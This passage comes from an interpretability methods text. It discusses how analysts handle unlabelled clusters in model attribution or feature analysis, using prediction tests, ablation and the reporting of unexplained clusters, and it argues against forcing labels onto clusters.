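An analyst can learn a lot about a cluster before anyone names it. The record of an unnamed cluster needs at least a neutral identifier, the cluster's members, the circuit, the pool of texts and the algorithm's settings. It also helps to record failed descriptions, with the examples that refuted them, so that the next person doesn't try them again.

Predicting which texts belong to a cluster is a good test of whether the cluster has anything to name. The analyst can compute attribution scores for new texts, assign each text to the nearest cluster and check that the cluster's circuit works on its new members. People can then try Paulo and Belrose's test on the cluster, taking the odd text from a neighbouring cluster to make the test harder. In 20 trials, someone guessing would average 4 correct answers and have only about a 3 per cent chance of getting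 8 or more.

Ablation doesn't need a label either. If removing the parts of the model most important to the cluster changes predictions a lot on new members and hardly at all on other examples, the cluster marks a real difference in how the model works. The size and direction of the changes may also suggest a description.

If none of this produces a label, the honest course is to report the cluster as unexplained and say how much of the data it covers. Researchers rarely do this, because a list of unexplained clusters looks like a failure and takes up space. But leaving them out distorts the picture of the model. Rosser's top atoms, for example, are mostly formulaic tasks, which have similar gradients and are easy to recognise. A reader who saw only that list would conclude that fine-tuning teaches formulaic tasks, when the method may just be best at finding them. Sun and Stolfo also later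 assigned functions to frequently active features that would have been lost if everything that looked like noise had been discarded. The features that Patel and colleagues' system left ungrouped could include some that matter in the same way.

Forcing a label on a cluster usually does more harm than leaving it unnamed, which at least shows that it is still unexplained. A vague label like the one for the chess concept makes the cluster look finished, so nobody has a reason to return to it with a better idea.

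Keeping everything also has a drawback, since an analyst who spent an hour on each of Rosser's 450 undescribed atoms would need nearly three months of full-time work. Rosser's whole procedure took only about 25 minutes, so it makes sense to repeat the clustering first, drop the clusters that don't reappear while recording how many there were, and spend the reading time on the rest.
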